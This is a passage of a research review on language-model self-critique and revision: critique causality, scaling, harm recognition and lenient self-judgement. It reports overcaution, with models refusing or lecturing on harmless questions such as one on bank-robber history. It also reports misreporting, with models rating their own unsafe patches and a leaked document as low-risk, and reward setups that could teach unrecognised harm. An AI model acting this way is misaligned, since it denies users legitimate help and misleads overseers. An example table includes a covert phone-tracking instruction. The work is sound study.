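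In one example, Qwen3-8B revised a martial-arts story that was meant to use calligraphy as a theme. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger part, and Qwen3-8B followed most of this advice. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge rated this critique higher, but Qwen3-8B made only a few isolated changes, and its score for following the critique fell from 8.75 to 3.50.

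TAIScore is also limited because its judge can see that a revision matches a critique, but not whether the reviser would have made the same change without it. The judge would probably credit the first theft critique with removing the shoplifting tips, though a direct revision would have removed them too. The test with swapped critiques is better evidence of whether critiques cause the changes, and it supports the method, since only the matching critiques produced a large gain.

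### When a model follows its own reasoning

A reviser's own view of the answer can also outweigh the critique. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions that invite stereotyping and continued prompts that invite toxic language. A larger model from DeepSeek supplied outside feedback, and in some runs the models also wrote out their own reasoning before answering.

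To measure the influence of a piece of text on an answer, the researchers calculated

(surprise at the answer with the text) / (surprise at the answer without it)

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer. A lower ratio means that the text did more to lead the model to its answer, and a ratio above 1 means that it made the answer less likely. For Mistral-7B, the model's own reasoning had the lower ratio, so it influenced the answer more than the outside feedback did. On toxic prompts, feedback alone reduced the average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.022, but feedback combined with the model's reasoning reduced it only to 0.029.

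Feedback may still have helped. On questions about age, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 58.6% of the time at first, 87.0% after instructions to avoid bias, and 98.8% after outside feedback. However, the unbiased answer to all these questions is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can score almost perfectly by learning to give that answer every time, so a high score is weak evidence that it understood the feedback.

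Liu and colleagues also showed Mistral-7B two of its own responses to a toxic prompt and had it choose the less toxic one. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. A model can evidently improve an answer without reliably recognizing which version is better, which is another reason not to treat its written critique as an explanation of the improvement.

The model's preference for its own reasoning fits the earlier finding that models overlook mistakes in their own text more often than the same mistakes in someone else's. If a wrong argument is already in the conversation, it can still influence the revision even when the critique is correct.

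### What this means for training data

If critiques don't cause the improvement, a developer who trains by imitation can leave them out, since the training examples never include them. The developer can use the saved model calls to generate more revisions and keep the best. The 2022 results support this for large models and obvious harms, but not for flaws that a model misses while rewriting, where a good critique can account for most of the gain.

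The choice of critic may matter less after training. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on pairs of a draft and a revision that a judge had preferred to it. The model's WritingBench score rose from 72.3 to 75.4 with the untrained critic's revisions and to 76.0 with those of the TAIScore critic, so the untrained critic's revisions were enough for most of the gain. Alternating between training the critic and training the model raised the score to 76.7. The comparison didn't include a model trained on uncritiqued revisions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain needed a critique.

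Using a judge to choose between revisions can also discard the cases where a critique made the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when it had feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the revisions written with and without feedback, it preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. In the other cases, it preferred the revision that still had the error or called a tie. Revisions written without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which may have swayed the judge. Preference pairs built from these judgments would sometimes train the model to prefer the uncorrected answer.

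The problem is more serious when the critique becomes training text, as in Bell and colleagues' later method. If the critiques in those examples don't guide the revisions, the model learns to write criticism that has little to do with what it changes. Anyone who then reads the critique to learn why an answer changed will get the wrong explanation. A developer can check for this with little effort by revising a sample of drafts again with the critiques removed or swapped and seeing whether the revisions get worse.

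## How critique and revision change with model size

Many of the models that critiqued or revised badly in the tests above were small, so the problem might shrink as models grow. Larger models have more knowledge and follow instructions better. But their own answers also contain fewer and subtler mistakes, which are harder to find. Self-critique improves with size only if a model's ability to find mistakes grows faster than its ability to avoid them.

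### Critiques of a model's own summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic test of how critique and revision change with model size, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the OpenAI study that also compared critiqued and direct revisions of summaries. They fine-tuned five pretrained models for these tasks on the same human-written examples. Because the models differed in pretraining data as well as size, the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted the fine-tuning examples, which usually improves with size.

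In one example, a villager tells a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should mention the video game.

Each model critiqued its own summaries, and people judged the critiques. Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, and people found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the strongest model's, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. But stronger models also wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw themselves.

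Judges could mark a critique as helpful even if it pointed out a minor problem. In one randomly chosen sample, all five of the largest model's critiques of a summary were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and the human judge marked three of them as helpful. The best model's critiques were also clearly less helpful than those written by people.

The people judging the summaries also evidently missed flaws. On longer passages, people working alone found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries, but in 78% when they could see eight of its critiques. If people miss more flaws in better summaries, the comparison between models is less reliable. The extra flaws weren't all trivial. When a person had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, others found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

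Saunders and colleagues saw "no strong reason" to think the trend was fundamental. They got less clear results on simpler artificial tasks, and they didn't know whether the trend would hold after reinforcement learning on both answers and critiques. This uncertainty matters more than it did in 2022 because developers now use reinforcement learning widely.

### Telling that an answer is poor and saying why

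A model might detect that a summary is bad without being able to explain the problem. To compare these abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues used each as a way of choosing between answers:

1. **Generator:** draw one answer at random. This is the baseline.
2. **Discriminator:** draw two answers, ask the model whether each has a flaw, and keep the one with the lower probability of "yes".
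3. **Critique:** draw two answers, have the model critique each, and have a person rate how serious the problem raised is. Keep the answer with the less serious problem. An invalid critique counts as no problem.

Suppose a model writes two summaries of an election report. Summary A names the wrong winner, and summary B leaves out the date. The model gives A an 80% chance of having a flaw and B a 40% chance, so the discriminator keeps B, the better summary. But the model's critique of A mentions only a spelling mistake, while its critique of B mentions the missing date, so the critique method keeps A.

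One way to score a method is to compare its choice with a single random answer. Let p be the share of pairs in which the method picks the better answer, and let the random answer be one of the two. Half the time, the method keeps that same answer, and a tie counts as half a win. The other half of the time, it keeps the other answer, which wins with probability p. The win rate is therefore

1/4 + p/2

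Guessing (p = 0.5) gives a win rate of 50%, the same as the generator, and always picking the better answer gives 75%. If the discriminator picks the better answer 70% of the time and critiques do so 60% of the time, their win rates are 60% and 55%. The generator-discriminator gap is then 10 points, and the generator-critique and critique-discriminator gaps are 5 points each.

On summaries, the discriminator (the model's yes-or-no judgements) and the critiques both beat the generator, perhaps by slightly more in larger models. Larger models got better at explaining flaws, but the discriminator still beat the critiques by about the same margin at every size.

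On the artificial tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques, the gap was positive for logic puzzles. It was negative for six-digit addition and reading questions, where choosing answers by critique worked better than choosing them by the yes-or-no score. The gap seemed to shrink with model size on most of these tasks but grow on the reading questions.

The gap is an imperfect measure of what a model leaves out of its critiques. The critique method has an advantage because a person or program discards invalid critiques, while nobody corrects the yes-or-no score. The discriminator may also use clues unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise a careless writer's style and predict a mistake without finding one.

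A further experiment came closer to what happens when a model trains on its own critiques and nobody throws out the invalid ones. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, using either its yes-or-no score for whether a summary had a flaw or its own rating of the best critique it could write. Writing more critiques helped, but the ratings never matched the yes-or-no score and seemed to level off below it. A developer using that model to label preference pairs would have gotten better labels from the yes-or-no score than from the critique ratings.

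A similar gap appears in critiques from newer models. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people check critiques from an existing benchmark, which treats a critique as good if its verdict on the answer is correct. The verdict was correct for 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those were of low quality.

### Which role repays a larger model

A critique-and-revision loop normally uses one model to draft, critique and revise, so making the model larger changes all three steps at once. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* by varying the size of only the generator, critic or reviser in each experiment and keeping the other two at the largest size. They tested six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion).

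The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the model in each role changed size, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second. The last column gives the average gain from adding the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic to a loop that otherwise revised without a critique. Scores are percentages except on the story task, where they are GPT-4's ratings of how well a new sentence fitted the story.

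| Task | Generator | Critic | Reviser | Smallest critic against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 | +9.7 to +10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 | +4.6 to +5.2 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 | +7.9 to +8.0 |
| Speeding up code | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 | +9.0 to +11.1 |
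| Completing a story | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 | +3.7 to +4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task in both model families. The reviser's size mattered most for Qwen3, but for Gemma 3 the generator's size mattered more on three of the five tasks. The researchers describe the gains from larger critics as marginal, which fits the code and story tasks better than the others. On news summaries, the 8-point spread among Qwen3 critics was larger than the gain from adding the smallest critic.

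To see why a bigger critic helped so little, the researchers rated samples of critiques from the 0.6B and 32B models by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small model's critiques and 70% of the large model's contained no misleading advice. The larger critic differed mainly in finding more errors. In one meeting plan, both critics noticed that a 75-minute meeting had only 60 minutes, but only the larger one noticed that another meeting started before the person was available. The reviser didn't always use the extra information.

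The tiny critic's gain over no critique is surprisingly large. In the earlier test on writing tasks, an untrained 120-billion-parameter model added only about half a point to direct revision's score. Meeting plans and puzzles have explicit rules, so even a weak critic can point out a violation. However, Yang and colleagues didn't try critiques written for a different draft, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the critique's content. They also didn't test using the critic's compute for another attempt, although a model that small uses little compute.

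*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) also reports that a weaker model's critiques improved a stronger model's answers, and that poor critiques reduced the benefit. Good critiques helped even when the stronger model started from a different draft, which suggests they work partly as hints about the problem. But a small model can be useful to a reviser without being a good judge. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that using Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions before a majority vote could make the vote less accurate.

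A reviser that is too small can be worse than having no reviser. With 32B models as generator and critic, revisions scored below the original drafts in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. On at least one task, even an 8B reviser was too small. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had spoiled a draft that the 32B reviser had not. In 41, the critique wasn't misleading, but the small reviser changed parts of the answer that were already right. In the other nine, it followed misleading critiques that the 32B reviser did not follow.

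In the break-even formula, a larger reviser helps partly because its damage rate is lower. However, the small revisers were working on a much better model's drafts, which gave them more to damage than their own drafts would have. A developer could still apply the result by using the strongest model for drafts and revisions and testing whether a smaller critic does as well.

### Critique ability in newer models

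Later measurements support the 2022 trend only in part. Size alone does not appear to make a model good at correcting itself. Tang and colleagues tested five of the largest conventional models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, on eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Self-critique lowered the average score of all five, by 1.8 to 5.1 points.

OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model tested, gained 3.3 points on average, but part of that gain looks doubtful. On a set of school science questions, self-critique raised its score from 68.1% to 87.5%, which was only level with the weakest of the other models' first attempts (87% to 94%). The same thing happened on a set of college mathematics problems, where its score rose from 20.1% to 44.1%. Critique may have fixed the form of its answers more than the reasoning. Its gain on MATH, from 81.3% to 91.4%, is more convincing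 because the final score was higher than every other model's first attempt. On two sets of harder multiple-choice questions, its score fell by 23 and 28 points.

Among newer models, too, size isn't the main difference between critics. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested whether models that handle text and images, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, object to flawed requests without being asked to check them. On average, the models objected in only about a third of cases. Scores for critique quality differed by less than 10 points between sizes of the same family, but sometimes by more than 30 points between families. Within the Qwen3-VL family, quality rose steadily from 38.7 at 8 billion parameters to 47.4 at 235 billion, a real but small gain for a model nearly thirty times as large.

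These were errors in the user's request, so the test is only weak evidence about how models handle their own drafts. It does suggest that training matters more than size. The earlier finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot suggests the same.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models judged proofs almost as accurately as frontier models but much less consistently across repeated attempts. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on valid and invalid proofs) was within about 10% of the frontier models'. Combining several differently worded prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the smaller model already had much of the ability, but the usual prompts didn't elicit it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that frontier models missed critical errors when checking advanced proofs, and that the models best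 at writing proofs weren't reliably the best at checking them.

When self-critique helps larger models more, the critique itself may not be the cause. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that self-critique improved truthfulness more in larger models, but rewriting the answer without a critique did just as well. With Llama-8B, reasoning step by step in a single pass scored 73.0%, and self-critique scored 73.5%.

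Larger models seem to gain more from their ability to compare answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on tasks such as writing fiction, using comparisons between pairs of answers as the reward. The trained model beat its starting version in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This fits the 2022 finding that models judge answers better than they explain their judgements, because the method needs only the judgement.

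### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by checking its own work. A model wrote 128 answers to each question, judged each one, and kept those it approved. The absolute gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all of them. The relative gap divides that gain by the room left for improvement:

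(accuracy of kept answers - accuracy of all answers) / (1 - accuracy of all answers)

If filtering raises one model from 60% to 70% and another from 90% to 92.5%, the absolute gaps are 10 and 2.5 points, but the relative gap is 25% for both. (Song and colleagues work this out question by question and then average.)

On mathematics, with suitable checking prompts, the relative gap (the gain from checking as a share of the model's remaining errors) grew steadily with pretraining computation. The absolute gap, measured in points, showed no such trend. The smallest models gained nothing from checking their work, even though they could solve some of the problems.

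Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers. With the other model held fixed, larger checkers produced larger gains, while larger generators reduced the gains because their errors were harder to detect. In self-critique, the same model fills both roles, so these two effects oppose each other as it grows.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models reject fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model wrote them. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and compared wrong solutions only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The problems were the same, so the difference came from the solutions. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. Strong models tended to miss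 something early, such as a case that needed separate treatment, and then reason consistently from there. The pattern held with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

A rough calculation suggests that this could make a large model's self-critique less reliable than a small one's. Suppose a small model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a large one gets 90. Suppose also that they catch their wrong answers at those two rates, 68% and 17%, and wrongly object to 5% of their right answers. The small model flags 27 wrong answers and 3 right ones, so about nine in ten of its objections are justified. The large model flags about 2 wrong answers and 4 or 5 right ones, so only about one in four is justified. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rarely reject a strong model's right answers, so 5% may be too high. At 1%, about two thirds of the large model's objections would be justified, but it would still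 miss about eight of its ten errors.

A reasoning model may also correct some errors before it finishes a draft, so most of the errors that remain are ones it has already missed in its own check.

Larger judges did little better on the hardest problems. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as the judges became more capable. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that can't solve the problem has no good standard for comparison. In 39% of the cases where judges wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake.

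Model size helps more when checking is much easier than solving, as with the SAT puzzles. Song and colleagues tested this on small Sudoku puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solved 8.8% of them, and keeping only the answers it approved raised its accuracy by 17 points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, so even an easy check can be too hard for a small model.

Factual questions have no such check. On a set of trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for Qwen2 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while their accuracy rose to 41%. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a more favourable pattern when they trained eight models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and this gap closed as they saw the fact more often, generally sooner in larger models. GPT-5.4 and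 Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages on stock prices and basketball scores.

The two results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject, while in the trivia test the models judged their own answers. A model may be able to reject a wrong date that someone else supplied, but a wrong date in its own draft is often the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

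## How well models recognise harm in their own answers

Recognising harm should be one of the easier parts of self-criticism, because harm, unlike a wrong date, is usually visible in the text itself. Tests of this skill measure three different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

| Task | What the model produces | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | A choice of the less harmful one | Labelling preference pairs |
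| Labelling one answer | A verdict, harmful or not | Choosing which drafts to revise or discard, or giving a reward |
| Writing a critique | A description of the harm, with no hint of what it is | Guiding the revision |

A model comparing two answers only has to rank them by harm. Labelling a single answer also requires judging how much harm is too much, and writing a critique requires finding the harm and describing it.

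### Judging answers the model didn't write

Bai and colleagues tested how well models could compare and label answers before using a model's judgements in Constitutional AI. Anthropic researchers had already ranked 221 pairs of answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but models now chose the better answer well over 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, the better answer was harmless and helpful, and the worse one was evasive.

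Accuracy on all 438 pairs rose with model size. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models a lot, and averaging over five separate lines of reasoning helped a little more. The 52-billion-parameter model came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons, and judging by the trend, larger models would match them.

The labelling test used conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to bait various models into harmful behaviour. The researchers kept 254 that people had rated at either extreme of a five-point harmfulness scale, half harmful and half ethical, and the models had to classify each one. Accuracy again improved with step-by-step reasoning, and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

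Neither test had models judge their own answers, and the second left out borderline cases. The tests are still a reasonable match for the second stage of Constitutional AI, where one model chose between answers that another had written. They are much weaker evidence about the first stage, where a model critiques its own draft.

Step-by-step reasoning also made the judge overconfident. It usually gave one answer a probability near 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's choices but removed most of its confidence.

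Later work found that comparisons are easy to sway when the answers are similar. *Safer or Luckier?* found its large apology effect by having 11 judges compare pairs of identical answers, one with an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 points and Command R favoured the plain copy by 49, while Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers moved its win rate by at most 15 points, but swapping the order of the answers moved it by up to 29. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to sway.

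Verdicts on single answers seem more stable than comparisons between two answers, at least in clear cases. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals. Text that changed only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of any judge's verdicts. When two answers are equally safe, a judge comparing them has little except wording to base its choice on.

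### Passing a safety test and missing the harm

Chacón Menke and Tan also gave their four small models multiple-choice safety questions and short moral scenarios. The table shows the scores after the models' refusals were removed. The multiple-choice column averages seven categories, such as physical health and illegal activities. R1-Llama is a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

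| Model | Multiple-choice safety questions | Moral scenarios | Usual reason a revision stayed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 73.6% | 56.2% | Missed the harm, or kept it and added warnings |
| Llama-3.1 | 80.8% | 59.4% | Kept the harm and added warnings |
| Gemma-2 | 79.7% | 71.8% | Missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5 | 79.1% | 53.7% | Missed the harm |

The multiple-choice scores did not predict how well models critiqued their own answers. R1-Llama had the lowest score but reduced harm the most, eliminating it in several categories. Gemma-2 did well on both tests but still overlooked harm in its own answers. The researchers suggest that R1-Llama benefited from reasoning before it answered.

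Qwen2.5's answers depended heavily on the form of the question. When the researchers asked whether a situation was wrong, it almost always answered "no", but it could usually pick the right option from a list. A list includes the correct judgement, but a model writing a critique has to raise the subject itself.

Some critiques proposed improvements to harmful answers, probably because the critic didn't recognise the harm and treated the answers as ordinary writing. For a draft on breaking into a house, such a critique might ask for clearer steps, which would make the revision more harmful. The study is small, with 15 prompts for each type of harm.

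Models with their refusals intact also recognise harmful requests more reliably than they answer them safely. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, disguised 500 harmful requests to make models more likely to comply. Qwen2.5-72B labelled every request as harmful but gave a safe answer to only 21% of them. In a test with four kinds of disguise, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 81% of requests, about three quarters of which it had labelled as harmful.

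An explicit check can close much of this gap. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks that involved harmful material. Telling the models to run a safety check first sharply reduced harmful responses in every model, and the models then followed their own verdicts more than 93% of the time. This is a good argument for including a critique step, although the models were checking the user's text, not their own.

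Ding and colleagues went further and trained models on their own verdicts. For each response, the model judged whether the request was harmful and whether its response was harmful, and the two verdicts set the reward:

| | Response judged safe | Response judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request judged harmful | +1 | -1 |
| Request judged safe | +0.5 | -0.5 |

If the model judged that a safe response didn't suit the request, the reward changed sign, which discouraged it from refusing everything. The weak point is the top left cell, because a harmful response that the model wrongly judged safe earned the highest possible reward. Training could therefore have taught the model to write harmful responses that it fails to recognise as harmful.

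That doesn't seem to have happened. After three rounds of training, the rate of harmful answers to the disguised requests, as rated by a separate GPT-based judge, fell from 34% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B. On a new set of harmful requests, some in unfamiliar disguises, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 51% to 3%. The models' verdicts on their own responses were therefore good enough for blatant harms, but these tests contained few subtle ones.

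Training also made the models slightly too cautious. On harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, Llama's refusal rate rose from 6% to 10% and Qwen's from 2% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the rates more, to 12% for Llama and 17% for Qwen.

### Leniency towards their own text

None of these tests shows whether a model judges its own text differently from the same text presented by someone else. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model fixed a bug in code where the researchers had planted comments, written as if by the maintainers, that called for insecure methods. The researchers kept only the patches that followed this advice. The model then rated each patch's security risk, either later in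 the same conversation or in a new one where the patch appeared in the user's message.

The models rated the same patches as less risky in the conversation where they had written them than in a new one. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. In an office email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the document. Large shifts toward higher risk ratings were five to ten times less common.

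The bias was largest for bad work, which makes it more damaging than if it raised all ratings equally. For ordinary bug fixes, the researchers ran tests to see which patches worked. In a new conversation, the models rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of possible pairs. This fell to 92% when they rated their own patch in a follow-up and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single response.

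Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The text's position in the conversation and whether the model had really produced it mattered more. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably help. The bias often disappeared when the code came from another model, so a developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of harmful answers could easily miss it. When essays the models hadn't written appeared as their own, three of the ten models became more lenient on average and seven became harsher.

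Constitutional AI asks for the critique in the same conversation as the draft, which is the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found leniency. However, many of its critique instructions assume that the draft is harmful, which encourages harsher critiques, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a neutral rating. No test has measured which effect is stronger. This leniency can't easily explain the failures of Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, because Chacón Menke and Tan pasted each draft into a new prompt as text to analyse.

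A model may also favour its own answers in a new conversation because it prefers its own style. The evidence on safety is mixed, and much of it does not separate favouritism from general leniency. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini rate the psychological safety of chatbot replies. Gemini scored its own replies 4.14 on average, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. But Gemini also gave higher scores across all replies, averaging 4.56 compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude, so general leniency accounts for about 0.7 points of the gap on its own replies and favouritism for perhaps 0.3. GPT-5 and Claude were about 0.12 points harsher on their own replies.

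*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared scores from model judges with human ratings. GPT-4o favoured its own family, scoring GPT-5's replies 0.85 points higher than people did. This was its largest overestimate, and its scores for open models were close to the human ratings or lower. Gemini 3 overrated every model, by 0.36 to 1.08 points.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports no sign of favouritism in judgements of harmful mental-health advice. Its evidence is that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed about as often on replies from an OpenAI model (60%) as on replies from a Google model (62%). This is a weak test because agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient. For five of the eight chatbots, the two judges agreed about as often as two coin flips would.

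Hiding the author's name probably wouldn't solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which measured the quality of medical answers rather than harm, found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship matters little.

### Missed harms and needless refusals in the training data

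When a model misses harm in a draft, the harmful answer can stay in the training data. When it objects to a harmless draft, the revision is likely to be a needless refusal or a lecture. Suppose a share h of drafts is harmful, the model misses a share m of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If every flagged draft becomes a refusal and every other draft stays as it is, the training data contains

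- harmful answers: hm
- needless refusals: (1 - h)f

If a model misses 20% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the rates of harmful final answers and needless refusals depend almost entirely on the prompts. If 90% of drafts are harmful, as might happen with prompts designed to provoke a helpful-only model, 18% of final answers are harmful and 0.5% are needless refusals. If only 1% of drafts are harmful, as with ordinary requests, 0.2% of final answers are harmful and about 5% are needless refusals.

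Automated graders can make many mistakes when judging harm. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) examined the errors of a grader that labelled other models' responses. The reported rates imply that it missed 76 of 146 harmful responses and flagged 233 harmless ones. In 143 of the false alarms, a safe response used alarming words, for example to offer crisis support or refuse a request. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful content was presented as an explanation or a lesson. A model checking its own drafts would encounter the same wording and framing.

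In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), three specialised safety judges also missed more harmful responses when the responses were rewritten as stories. The share missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. This is a particular problem for self-critique, because fictional framing may be why the model produced the harmful draft.

Some false alarms come from a mismatch in format. In the Japanese study, giving GPT-4o a reference answer helped it catch unsafe replies, but it also began to mark down short safe replies, such as a plain "no". A model that does this to its own drafts would replace brief refusals with long ones. Other false alarms reflect disagreement about what is safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge, Haiku, that marked most responses in one category as unsafe on the grounds that language models shouldn't give advice in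 regulated fields. Whether those verdicts are errors depends on the developer's policy.

People also disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on risks to children, parents judged whether model responses were acceptable. When a second parent rated the responses to a sample of 30 prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time. So a model that disagrees with one person's label on a borderline answer may not be wrong.

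Prompt wording can prevent some false alarms. Chacón Menke and Tan found that their models stopped flagging harmless drafts when the critique prompt listed the kinds of harm to look for and recommended refusing only "if necessary".

A needless refusal can enter the data even when the critique identifies no fault in the answer, as happened in Zhang's run of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B. A user asked which bank robbers had been the most effective at getting away with it, and the draft answer began listing historical robbers, starting with John Dillinger. The critique identified nothing offensive in the response but described the question as seeming to admire criminals. The revision dropped the list and warned about the severity of crime. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose an apology for being unable to provide any information over a lecture of this kind, so both stages taught the model not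 to answer a question about history.

Bai and colleagues limited this kind of damage by revising only the answers to prompts meant to provoke harm. Answers to ordinary requests went into the training data unrevised, so the model could not wrongly flag them as harmful. This protection depends on sorting the prompts correctly. The bank robbery question came from Anthropic's own collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

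## Changes of substance and changes of surface

A revision can read very differently from its draft and still contain the same fault. For example, Llama-3.1 added warnings to harmful answers but left the harmful content in. Measuring how often revision works therefore requires separating changes in an answer's content from changes in how it sounds.

One way to tell changes of substance from changes of surface is to list every claim and instruction in the draft and check what happened to each in the revision. A revision changes the substance if it alters or drops an item on the list, or adds one that the answer needed. For example, it might change the final answer, withdraw a claim, correct a step in an argument, or remove a dangerous detail. It changes only the surface if it keeps every item and just changes the tone, length, order or format, or adds a hedge or disclaimer.

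| Draft | Surface revision | Substantive revision |
|---|---|---|
| To read your partner's messages, install a tracking app on their phone while they sleep. | Privacy matters in any relationship, so think carefully first. If you go ahead, install a tracking app on their phone while they sleep. | I won't help you read someone's messages in secret. If you're worried about the relationship, I can help you plan a conversation. |
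| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. | The Eiffel Tower first opened its doors to visitors in the year 1899. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. |

The surface revision about the phone sounds more responsible, but a reader could follow it as easily as the draft. Hedges are a borderline case, because "probably opened in 1899" makes the reader a little less sure of a false date without withdrawing it. A change of substance can also make an answer worse, as when a model changes the correct date, 1889, to 1899.

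### Comparing a draft with its revision

The simplest method is to sort edits by type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model label revisions as improving content (facts, completeness or logic), style (tone, conciseness or formatting), or nothing. These labels don't show whether an edit was correct.

Checking each claim separately can show whether a revision fixed an error, and this is easiest when researchers planted the error themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a judge model a description of the right fix and asked whether the revision had made it. On planted errors, the judge agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On complaints from real users, where the fault was less clear, kappa was 0.24.

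For questions with one right answer, *The Calibration Floor* splits the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = C + R - L

C is the share of questions on which a readable answer went from wrong to right, minus the share on which one went from right to wrong. R is the share on which only the revision was readable, and it was right. L is the share on which only the draft was readable, and it was right. Only C can show that revision changed the substance of an answer. For example, suppose revision raises the number of right answers from 60 to 70 out of 100 by making nine unreadable answers readable and right, correcting two readable answers, and making one readable right answer wrong. Then C is 1 point and R is 9 points.

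These results came mostly from small models. In the 12 combinations of model and task where the scoring program often failed to read an answer, the format parts outweighed C. Making the models finish their existing text with a readable answer closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and C. In five tests of two much larger models, C was exactly zero, although accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points. Four of those five tests are weaker evidence because they had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's own standard.

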